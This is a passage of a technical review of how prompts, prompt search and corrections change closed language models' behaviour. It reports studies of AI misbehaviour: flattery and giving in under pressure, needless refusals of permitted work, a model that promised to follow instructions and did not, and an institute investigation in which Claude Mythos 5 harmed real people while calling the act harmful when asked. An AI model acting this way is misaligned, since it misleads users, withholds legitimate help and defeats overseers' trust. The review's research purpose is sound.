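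### Whether the closed model has been edited

SERAC and postEdit leave GPT-4o's own answer unchanged and change only the answer the user sees. This doesn't matter to a chatbot's users, but it affects what an experiment measures. SERAC's in-scope answers come entirely from the small model, so its edit success doesn't measure anything about the closed model. Mitchell and colleagues found nearly identical scores when they attached the same editor to T5 models of different sizes. postEdit uses the closed model's answer, but the new fact and anything that follows from it come from the memory and the post-editor.

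An in-context correction is closer to a real edit than post-editing is, because the closed model itself combines the new fact with its other stored knowledge. It can infer that the capital of Rutte's home country is Amsterdam, whereas a post-editor that receives the answer "Oslo" has to make the connection on its own. Proxy-tuning falls between the two, since the large model's scores still contribute to every token.

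## Changing behaviour with instructions, examples and automatic prompt search

Prompts can also change how a closed model behaves, for example by stopping it from praising every business plan it reads. A behaviour seldom has one right answer that a program can search for, so the researcher lists situations in which the model should act differently and similar ones in which it should behave as before. The similar situations serve the same purpose as the out-of-scope questions in the NATO test.

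| Behaviour | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model stops giving in to users who are wrong and insist | It still accepts corrections backed by evidence |
| Needless refusal | It explains how to kill a frozen computer process | It still refuses dangerous requests |
| Biased judgement | An essay gets the same mark whether the model reads it first or last | Better essays still get higher marks |
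| Format | Every answer arrives as a valid table | The facts in the answer |
| Reasoning errors | It solves problems it used to get wrong | It still solves the ones it got right |

A system prompt can reduce refusals only within limits, because the provider's rules outrank the developer's.

### Taking flattery through the whole procedure

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattery and, usually, agreement with false claims. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) illustrates it with a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately and wants help with a complaint. The model should point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent, and it should not drop the point just because the lead insists. It should revise its answer if the lead then produces a message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate.

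To measure the baseline rate, Pulipaka and colleagues had one open model play the user for five messages in each scenario and another grade the whole conversation. A test with one question per conversation would have missed most of the failures, since 94 per cent came after the model's first reply. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for flattery and 110 for coldness, which here means ignoring, distorting or overriding what users say about their feelings and choices.

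The researchers then added a "factual" system prompt that tells the model to put accuracy first. A third prompt, called "optimal", keeps the rules about holding a position under pressure but also asks for proportionate warmth. The failure rates below are in per cent.

| Model | Flattery: baseline | Factual | Optimal | Coldness: baseline | Factual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
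| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | not run | 0.9 | 25.5 | not run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | not run | 1.8 | 12.8 | not run |

The factual prompt removed most of the flattery but made the models colder. The optimal prompt seems to keep them warm, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own grading rules. It also reduced flattery much less outside the flattery scenarios. In the 110 coldness scenarios, where users talk about their fears and hurts, GPT-6 Astra flattered them 14.5 per cent of the time with or without the optimal prompt. Gemini's rate fell from 65.5 to 47.3 per cent with the optimal prompt, compared with 16.4 per cent under the factual prompt.

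The next thing to try is adding a few demonstrations to the prompt, which Pulipaka and colleagues did not test. For the missed deadline, these could include a reply that holds its position when the lead merely insists, a reply that accepts the claim after the colleague's admission, and a reply that acknowledges the lead's frustration without taking sides. Without the example of justified agreement, the model could learn to contradict everybody, just as IKE without its retain demonstrations gave the new answer to almost any question.

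The unseen test cases should include new kinds of pressure as well as new topics. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried an anti-flattery system prompt on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. When users merely asserted a wrong answer, the share of questions on which the model gave in fell from 57 to 22 per cent. When they added an argument for the wrong answer, it fell only from 90 to 79 per cent. The prompt also reduced accuracy when nobody was pressing the model, from 57 to 36 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

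Needless contradiction is harder to notice, because a model that rarely changes its answer scores well on any test in which the user is always wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore also gave models the right answer to questions they had got wrong, and attributed it either to the user or to a reliable source such as a textbook. Counting right and wrong answers together, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. Opus's lower rate looks less impressive because it also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet. On the two Claude models and two versions of GPT-5.6, anti-flattery prompts lowered the adoption rates for users and reliable sources together, with a correlation of 0.87.

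In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, by contrast, none of the eight models ever failed the rule about changing position when the evidence changes, even with the factual prompt. This is probably because their users supply details the model can assess, whereas Shapira and colleagues' sources only state an answer. A company whose users often know more than the model, such as one serving doctors, should test both kinds of input.

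### Instructions, reasons and demonstrations

Telling a model not to flatter doesn't always work. *SWAY* (2026) tested the instruction "Do not be sycophantic", along with a line about ignoring the user's premise, and found that it increased flattery in some models and only partly reduced it in Claude Sonnet and Opus. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had more success with Gemini by prohibiting specific acts, namely agreeing with false premises, flattering the user and validating unfounded beliefs. This short prohibition worked better than an elaborate reasoning procedure on seven of eight Gemini versions. The wording may not be the only reason for the different results, since *SWAY* allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Concrete instructions are also easier to test.

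In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow a formatting instruction better when it includes a reason. They told the agents to put a certain comment in every function they wrote or changed, and worded the rule in four ways. The version with a reason explained that an audit system used the comment to find the agents' work. Each agent did 86 programming tasks three times per wording, and a run counted as a success only if every function had the comment.

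| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you change | 78.0 | 71.6 |
| The same, with the reason | 77.2 | 49.4 |
| If you change a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 |
| Never change a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 |

Including the reason did not change Opus's compliance, but it lowered Sonnet's by 22 points and raised that of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 7 to 20 per cent. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so a different reason might have worked better. The conditional wording did worse than the direct wording on all three models, perhaps because the agent must first detect that the condition applies.

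The strength of the verb can matter too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that Grok and DeepSeek models largely stopped complying when the rule used a weaker verb than "must", while Llama 4 and Qwen 3.5 complied regardless.

A model's promise to follow an instruction is poor evidence that it will. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gave models an instruction about how to work through a set of files. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the instruction but did not.

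Demonstrations help most when the task has conventions that are hard to describe. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran an older prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, on GPT-4.1 mini with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations raised the average score across six tasks only from 57.1 to 58.7 per cent. The entire gain came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Demonstrations added 20 points there, but lowered the average on the other five tasks from 61.0 to 58.8 per cent.

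*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results on the open model DeepSeek-V3. Demonstrations raised accuracy from 64 to 85 per cent when the model classified sentences as subjective or objective, but lowered it from 85 to 79 per cent on medical exam questions. It makes sense to start with a direct instruction and add demonstrations if the failures suggest that the model has misunderstood what is wanted.

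### How automatic prompt search works

Writing and testing such variants by hand is slow, so researchers let a language model do it. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Propose: start with a simple prompt, such as "Help the user with their work problem."
2. Score: run the closed model with this prompt on a development set of cases and grade the results.
3. Read the failures: show a second model, often called the reflector, the prompt, some of the conversations and the grader's comments.
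4. Revise: have the reflector write a new prompt that addresses what went wrong.
5. Select: score the new prompt, keep it if it does better, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Automatic prompt search needs only text from the closed model. OPRO, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, shows a model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. The model sees no analysis of the errors, so it can tell which prompts worked but not why. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on five hard reasoning tasks, OPRO raised DeepSeek-V3's average from 77.5 to 85.5 per cent, while APO, which does analyse the errors, reached 88.1.

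### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, reads the failures and also keeps several prompts in play. It divides the development data into a feedback set, from which the reflector learns, and a selection set, which it uses only for scores. Each round goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few cases from the feedback set.
2. A feedback function returns a score and an explanation for each case, such as a compiler's error message or the rule that an answer broke.
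3. The reflector reads the prompt, the model's work and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few cases. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. When a system has several prompts, such as one for searching and one for answering, GEPA improves them in turn.

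In step 1, GEPA can pick a prompt that doesn't have the best average if it is the best on some scenario. Suppose the selection set has four flattery scenarios. Prompt A passes scenarios 1, 2 and 3, prompt B passes only scenario 4, and prompt C passes 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every scenario and better on one. It keeps B because no other prompt passes scenario 4. It then picks A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼, in proportion to the number of scenarios on which each is best. If it always picked the prompt with the best average, it would never build on what B gets right. Over four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the prompt with the best average.

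On Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to favour answers that score above their group's average. They also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Qwen3 8B: baseline | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: baseline | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
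| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (keeping private data private) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

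GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (runs of the system on one case) per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA's lead shows that text feedback is an efficient way to learn from few attempts, but not that prompts beat training in general. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and a model with 8 billion parameters may gain more from longer training. GRPO did better on AIME, though its 6-point lead there is only about two of the 30 problems.

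Prompts found for one model work reasonably well on others. Those found with GEPA for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score to 62.0 per cent, achieving about three quarters of the gain from searching on GPT-4.1 mini directly. A researcher can therefore do most of the search on a cheap open model and pay for the closed one only at the end.

One prompt may not suit every case. In *Contexting as Recommendation*, Zhu, Ou and colleagues (2026) sorted questions into five groups by meaning and searched for a prompt for each. Matching prompts to groups scored 89.1, compared with 84.6 for the best single prompt. To reduce flattery, a program could choose between one prompt for requests to review work and another for personal advice.

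### Agentic Context Engineering

GEPA rewrites the whole prompt each time, which can lose lessons from earlier rounds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed this with another method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent scored with no notes.

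Their own method, ACE, stores the prompt as a list of separate notes. Each note has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the model. ACE gives a language model three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which notes were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed notes.

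An ordinary program then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model ever rewrites the whole text.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. In AppWorld tasks, an agent writes code to operate apps such as email. The finance average combines scores for labelling terms in company reports and calculating with financial formulas.

| Method | AppWorld average (%) | Finance average (%) |
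|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Demonstrations | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | 59.4 | 81.9 |

ACE also needed only 357 rollouts on AppWorld, against GEPA's 1,434. These comparisons are with other ways of writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' main tables have no reinforcement learning baseline. GEPA's lead over GRPO was measured on other tasks and a smaller model, so it can't be added to ACE's lead over GEPA.

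ACE's prompts are long, but they stay the same from one request to the next, so the provider can cache its processing of them and reuse it. With GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API, 92 per cent of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 83 per cent.

ACE suits agents that must remember many details about their tools. Zhang and colleagues say that some tasks need only a short instruction, and correcting flattery is probably one of them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a newer method that also searches for better procedures for writing the notes, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth of the rollouts.

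### What the reflector should see

Both methods depend on the evidence given to the reflector. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) varied that evidence while keeping a GEPA-like search fixed, and used the open model Qwen3.5-9B for every role. These are five of their nine strategies, each with its average gain over the starting prompt across five test sets.

| What the reflector saw | Average gain (points) |
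|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 |
| Failures and successes in similar numbers | 7.5 |
| Examples in every other round, none in between | 5.2 |
| A random sample of results | 3.6 |
| No examples, and no quick test of new prompts | 1.4 |

The "failures only" strategy leads almost entirely because of LiveBench-Math, where its accuracy rose from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. Without that dataset, its average gain is about 1.5 points, compared with about 3.3 for the alternating strategy. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per dataset, so chance may explain some of these differences.

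Testing new prompts seems to help more reliably. Even when the reflector saw no examples, trying its prompts on a few cases and discarding those that did no better raised the average gain from 1.4 to 4.5 points. Letting a language model judge which new prompt looked best gave a gain of only 2.2 points.

When the aim is to reduce flattery, showing the reflector only conversations in which the model gave in could be risky, because the resulting prompt might also discourage the model from agreeing when the user is right. Zhou and Cheng's figures suggest that including conversations in which the model rightly agreed has little downside.

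### How a searched prompt overfits

A search can raise the score on its development set without making the model better. One reason is luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true pass rate $p$ of 70 per cent, and the researcher scores each on $n = 100$ different cases. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about

$$p + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.046 \approx 0.79,$$

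so the winner appears to be 9 points better than it is. (The factor 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution.) If all the prompts face the same cases, their scores rise and fall together and the effect is smaller.

The other reason is that the reflector writes details of the development cases into the prompt. Shi and colleagues found that methods that revise the prompt in response to failures improve most in the first two or three steps, then fill it with details of particular cases. Their method, GRACE, gives the reflector successes as well as failures and rejects any revision that doesn't improve the score on separate validation data. After five rejections in a row, it condenses the prompt to its general rules. GRACE scored 94.1 per cent on the reasoning tasks, compared with 88.1 for APO.

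Both problems show up on held-out data, which neither the reflector nor the selection step has used. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, eight of Zhou and Cheng's nine searches found a prompt that beat the starting prompt by 4 to 7 points on the selection data, but all eight did worse than the starting prompt on the held-out test. The ninth search kept the starting prompt. On IFBench, the average gain shrank from 10.7 points on the selection data to 2.9 on the held-out test. On the two mathematics sets, however, the held-out gains were larger than the selection gains, so a gap between the two scores can also mean that one set is harder.

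Agrawal and colleagues' results include a clear failure of this kind. With Qwen3 8B, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts produced a prompt that scored 28.2 per cent on IFBench, almost 9 points below the starting prompt. The starting prompt remained a candidate throughout the search, so the merged prompt must have scored at least as well on the selection set.

A held-out set is a fair test of a prompt only if the researcher doesn't use it to choose the prompt. Shi and colleagues ran the prompts with the best validation scores on the test set and reported the best result, so the test set became part of the selection. For flattery, a researcher could search for prompts on 200 scenarios, select the best one on another 100, and set aside 200 more with different topics and kinds of pressure. The researcher would then run the starting prompt and the selected prompt once each on those last 200.

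The final test of a prompt is how well it works for real users. Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, first tests each new prompt for its support agents offline. If it does at least as well as the current prompt, Nubank compares the two on live customers. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a customer recommendation score for the card-delivery agent rose by 37 points over earlier versions. That gain came from the whole redesign, including new tools, so the prompts account for only part of it.

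### Asking a model to check its own answer

In self-correction, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Early results were poor when the model had no outside feedback. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one round and 89.0 per cent after two.

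The request to check adds no information about the problem, but it hints that something is wrong. Shapira and colleagues measured the effect of such a hint on Llama 3.1 8B, with a user who doubted the model's answer without suggesting another. The doubt lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 3.3 and those of a wrong answer by 1.6. On Qwen2.5 7B, doubt also lowered the log-odds of right answers more than those of wrong ones.

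Outside feedback can help when correct answers are unavailable. On AppWorld, where ACE had feedback on whether its code ran, it gained 14.8 points without correct answers. When it labelled financial terms as they arrived, with neither correct answers nor code to run, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. It still improved on the financial formulas without correct answers, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation more easily than it can verify a label.

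The model also has to be able to use the feedback. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip and revise them up to ten times using compiler errors and speed measurements. The programs used 4.3 per cent of the chip's vector capacity on average. With a single prompt that GEPA had generated from such errors, the same procedure reached 26.9 per cent.

Current reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, often testing a result, finding a mistake and starting again within their hidden reasoning. Their training rewards correct solutions to problems that a program can grade. GPT-4 in 2023 had no such training, so its losses when checking its work are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra does when it checks its own.

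Pressing a current model on its answer can still make the answer worse. In Pulipaka and colleagues' baseline runs, models most often failed by giving up a supported position without new evidence, which they did in a third of the flattery scenarios on average. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested also readily accepted false answers that appeared to come from a lookup tool, so a faulty checker can be worse than none. If a reliable check exists, such as a calculator or a test suite, the program should run it and send the model the result. Otherwise, the researcher can compare asking the model to check its answer with asking the question again in a new conversation, which costs about the same and doesn't suggest that the first answer was wrong.

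## Why models ignore corrections in their prompts

A correction can fail by having no effect, as well as by changing answers it shouldn't. For example, the prompt states that Mark Rutte leads NATO, but GPT-4o still names Jens Stoltenberg. The model may have learned the old fact too firmly, the prompt may be so long that one line has little effect, or a higher-priority instruction may override the correction. Sometimes a model names Rutte when asked who leads NATO, but uses Stoltenberg's name when writing a letter to NATO's leader. Rewording the correction helps in only some of these cases, so it is useful to find the cause first.

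### Conflict with what the model learned in training

When the prompt contradicts a learned fact, the model can use either. Earlier research that Jeripity Venkata cites traced this behavior partly to attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads mainly recall learned facts, and others mainly copy from the prompt. The more often a fact appeared in training, the harder it is to override in the prompt.

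*ClashEval* (2024) tested how models of its time answered questions when a document in the prompt conflicted with their own answer. On some questions only the document was correct, and on others only the model's own answer was.

| Model | Adopted the document's answer when it was right (%) | Adopted it when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 |
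| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted true corrections equally often, but Opus accepted only about half as many false ones. Users should want a model to reject false corrections, and Opus's figures suggest that a model can do this without becoming less willing to accept true ones. GPT-4o would still score better on a benchmark like CounterFact, where all the new facts are false. Anyone choosing a model to correct should therefore test it with both true and false statements.

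A model can treat a recent event as an error. For example, GPT-4o's training data predate Rutte's appointment, so little in its weights distinguishes the real appointment from an invented one.

Closed models in 2026 adopt almost any fact stated in a single sentence before the question. They start to resist corrections once they have given their own answer, mostly on well-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often three models adopted a false statement about subjects in the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds.

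| Model | Little-known, statement first (%) | Little-known, after the model's answer (%) | Well-known, statement first (%) | Well-known, after the model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |

A model's old answer leads it to ignore a correction only if that answer appears in the conversation as the model's own message. When the user's message only reported the old answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false statement given as a correction 98.2 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 94.2 per cent of the time.

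One sign of this kind of conflict is that corrections work for obscure facts but fail for famous ones, especially late in a conversation. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation with the correction at the top. For well-known subjects, putting the correction first rather than later made a difference of 27 points for Claude and 28 for GPT-5.5. A program that keeps the message history can do the same by inserting the correction before the first question and asking for a new answer.

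Another remedy is to tell the model which source to trust. Jeripity Venkata tested this on 100 of the questions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false statement practically every time, including the open model Llama 4 Maverick, which had followed a bare statement only about 85 per cent of the time. When the models were told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the statement 6.1 per cent of the time, Claude 7.6 and Gemini 11.8. The models had not answered beforehand in either condition, so it isn't clear that the instruction would get a model to follow a correction given after it has already answered.

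An instruction to use only the supplied text also removes the model's defence against a false entry in the memory, and a model that follows it literally can't name the capital of Peru unless the text gives it. A narrower wording, such as "for the current head of NATO, rely on this line", is probably safer, but the researcher should still test it on the out-of-scope questions.

Models resist implausible facts even when they haven't answered yet. Of the 60 bare statements that Llama rejected, a minority were chronologically impossible. For example, one was that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

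Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, studied subtler falsehoods. They chose 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models each answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. A language model wrote documents supporting a wrong answer, and each tested model had to use them in a task, such as drafting a leaflet. Nearly all responses pointed out the conflict when the document was least plausible, but only about a quarter did when it was most plausible.

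When faced with a conflict, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 more often declined the task. Someone who supplies a true but surprising fact can therefore recognize a conflict by an added caveat, an unwanted "correction" of the fact or a refusal. Making the text look more official may not help. Sonnet 5 declined the task more often as the documents became more formal, possibly because the more formal documents were longer and contained more false details for it to notice.

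### Long inputs and long lists of rules

The line about Rutte is harder for the model to find in a long prompt than in a short one, because it sits among thousands of other tokens. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test in which the question and the relevant fact shared no words, so the model couldn't find the fact by matching words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent on short inputs to 69.7 per cent on inputs of 32,000 tokens. Experiments on small networks suggest that this happens partly because attention spreads over too many items.

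Several instructions can also overload a model when the text is short. This is hard to measure because longer lists usually contain harder instructions too. Kutomanov avoided the problem by making every rule the same kind of task, which was to replace one particular word with another in a meaningless text. A program checked every replacement. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 per cent of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was about 18 or 19.

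GPT-4o mini is small and old, but larger models have limits too. In a 2025 experiment that Kutomanov describes, 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best models included 68 per cent of them, and most errors were omissions. In a 2026 test of five models, almost every answer broke at least one rule once the prompt contained 80 rules, however the tester presented them.

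That last result may be less serious than it sounds, because small failure rates add up across rules, as they do when a program retrieves several corrections. A model that follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 1.7 per cent of its answers ($0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$), but would break only four rules per answer on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on which four it breaks. A store of 80 factual corrections is easier to follow than 80 rules of behaviour, because a question about NATO needs only one or two of the facts, whereas a rule about tone applies to every answer.

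Models also follow corrections less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models and one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, followed rules over 50 user messages. The rules, such as a ban on pronouns, came from real conversations. An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first answer and the fiftieth.

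| Rules | Average fall, all models (%) | Fall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26 | up to 12 |
| Three, from the start | 38 | 25 |
| Three, added one after another | 63 | 40 |

Gemini did best overall, but with three rules its accuracy ended below 60 per cent. Another language model graded the answers. When tested on answers of known quality, it wrongly failed 11.5 per cent of those that followed the rule and passed only 0.7 per cent of those that broke it. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too low as a result, but that bias alone wouldn't make them fall as the conversation went on.

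If the prompt's length or load is the problem, the correction works when sent alone with the question but fails inside the full prompt. In a conversation, the model follows it in the first few answers and then stops. The usual remedy is to repeat the correction just before the latest question. In a 2024 test of three models, cited by Kutomanov, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share of requirements met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. In a 2026 test, repeating the instruction at the end often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent.

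Canaverde and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they replaced a rule with a new one. Accuracy returned to its initial level, but then fell faster than it had after the first message. A program that repeats corrections should therefore repeat them regularly, perhaps with every request, since a 30-token line costs little.

Repeating a correction doesn't always help. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) moved a rule within a written specification without changing the rule's wording, and compliance rose from 23 to 42 per cent. Compliance was lower when the rule appeared in both places than when it appeared only in the better one. Placement affected only one of the two systems that implemented the specification. The other followed the rule 3 to 6 per cent of the time wherever it appeared. If a repeated correction still fails, it makes sense to try moving it before repeating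 it again.

Kutomanov describes an experiment in which models read a stream of updates and then had to name the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two items but less than 5 per cent of the time with 46, even when the input was not longer. This is another reason to let a program remove superseded corrections before the model sees them.

### Instructions that outrank the correction

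Providers train their models to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI describes its ranking in the Model Spec, a public account of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb. Other rules are defaults that a user can change. For example, a user who asks for a mocking speech about themselves should generally get one, despite a default against abuse.

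On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its Model Spec organised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in practice to the old one, so the earlier account of authority levels probably still applies.

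A user's correction can fail because an instruction with higher priority overrides it, and the user may not know that instruction exists. Suppose a company wrote a system prompt in 2023 that tells its chatbot to answer questions about NATO only from a list in the prompt, and the list still names Stoltenberg as secretary general. A customer may correctly write that Rutte has taken over, but the developer's instruction outranks the customer's message. The customer can't see the list and will probably conclude that the model can't be corrected. The developer can find the cause by sending the same message through the API with an empty system prompt. If the correction then works, something in the system prompt was blocking it. If it fails under every wording and in every position, a provider rule is the more likely cause, and further rewording is unlikely to help.

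Training a model to respect ranks doesn't guarantee that it will follow a high-ranking rule more reliably. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same 160 rules in the system prompt and in the user's message, with no conflicting instructions. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 1.8 points for another Qwen model and 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini Flash's compliance also dropped sharply beyond about 46 rules in the user's message, compared with 82 in the system prompt.

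A developer whose correction fails can therefore try both positions and keep the better one. If these figures are typical, the gain will be a few points at most. But none of the 160 rules conflicted with another instruction, so the result doesn't show which instruction a model follows when two conflict.

To test whether a model follows the higher-ranked instruction, a researcher has to create a conflict and then reverse it. Suppose the system prompt asks for metric units, the user asks for imperial ones, and the model answers in metric. It may be following the system prompt because of its rank, or it may favor metric regardless of rank. If the researcher swaps the two instructions, a model that follows rank switches to imperial, while one that favors metric still uses metric. A model that follows the most recent instruction uses the user's units both times. Repeating the test with several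 such pairs gives the share of conflicts in which the model follows the higher-ranked instruction.

Rules in documents need a slightly different test, because agents often read them only after starting a task. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) puts the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task refers to. In one scenario, a payment needs two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The user has no authority to lift the rule in either version. A third version omits the rule and permits the payment, so an agent that still refuses it is overcautious. A company can use the same design to check whether its agent follows a correction that appears only in its handbook.

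### Knowing a fact without acting on it

A model can also receive a correction, answer every test question in line with it and still act as it did before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, investigated a serious case in October 2026. During one of the institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted harmfully towards real people who had no part in the test.

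Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, which they edited to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the act. After about four additions, the model, when asked, described the act as harmful and out of bounds more often than not. But when allowed to carry on, it went ahead as often as before, and did so in every run even with all 16 additions.

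Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead with an act they called harmful when asked. The size of this gap between what they said and what they did depended on the question. When the question was only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

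Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they did not test this explanation. Mythos 5 also often concluded from weak evidence that its target was part of the simulation. In many runs, models acted without considering possible harm.

The most useful result for corrections is that an explicit order changed the model's behaviour far more than information did. The 16 additions gave the model strong reasons to stop, but it still went ahead. When the researchers also added an order not to act, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent. The researchers put the order in the summary, but developers would normally put it in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might work better.

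Luo and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in their multiple-choice tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned a conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Gemini and the open Qwen model sometimes pointed out the conflict to the user but still chose the document's wrong answer.

A user can detect this failure by comparing the model's answer about the corrected fact with its actions in the task. If an agent names Rutte when asked but still addresses NATO's invitation to Stoltenberg, adding evidence that Rutte holds the office is unlikely to help. An instruction that names the action, such as "address all letters to NATO's secretary general to Mark Rutte", is more likely to work. Where even a 3 per cent failure rate would be too high, a program outside the model should check the action and block it if it is wrong.

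## How prompting compares with changing the weights

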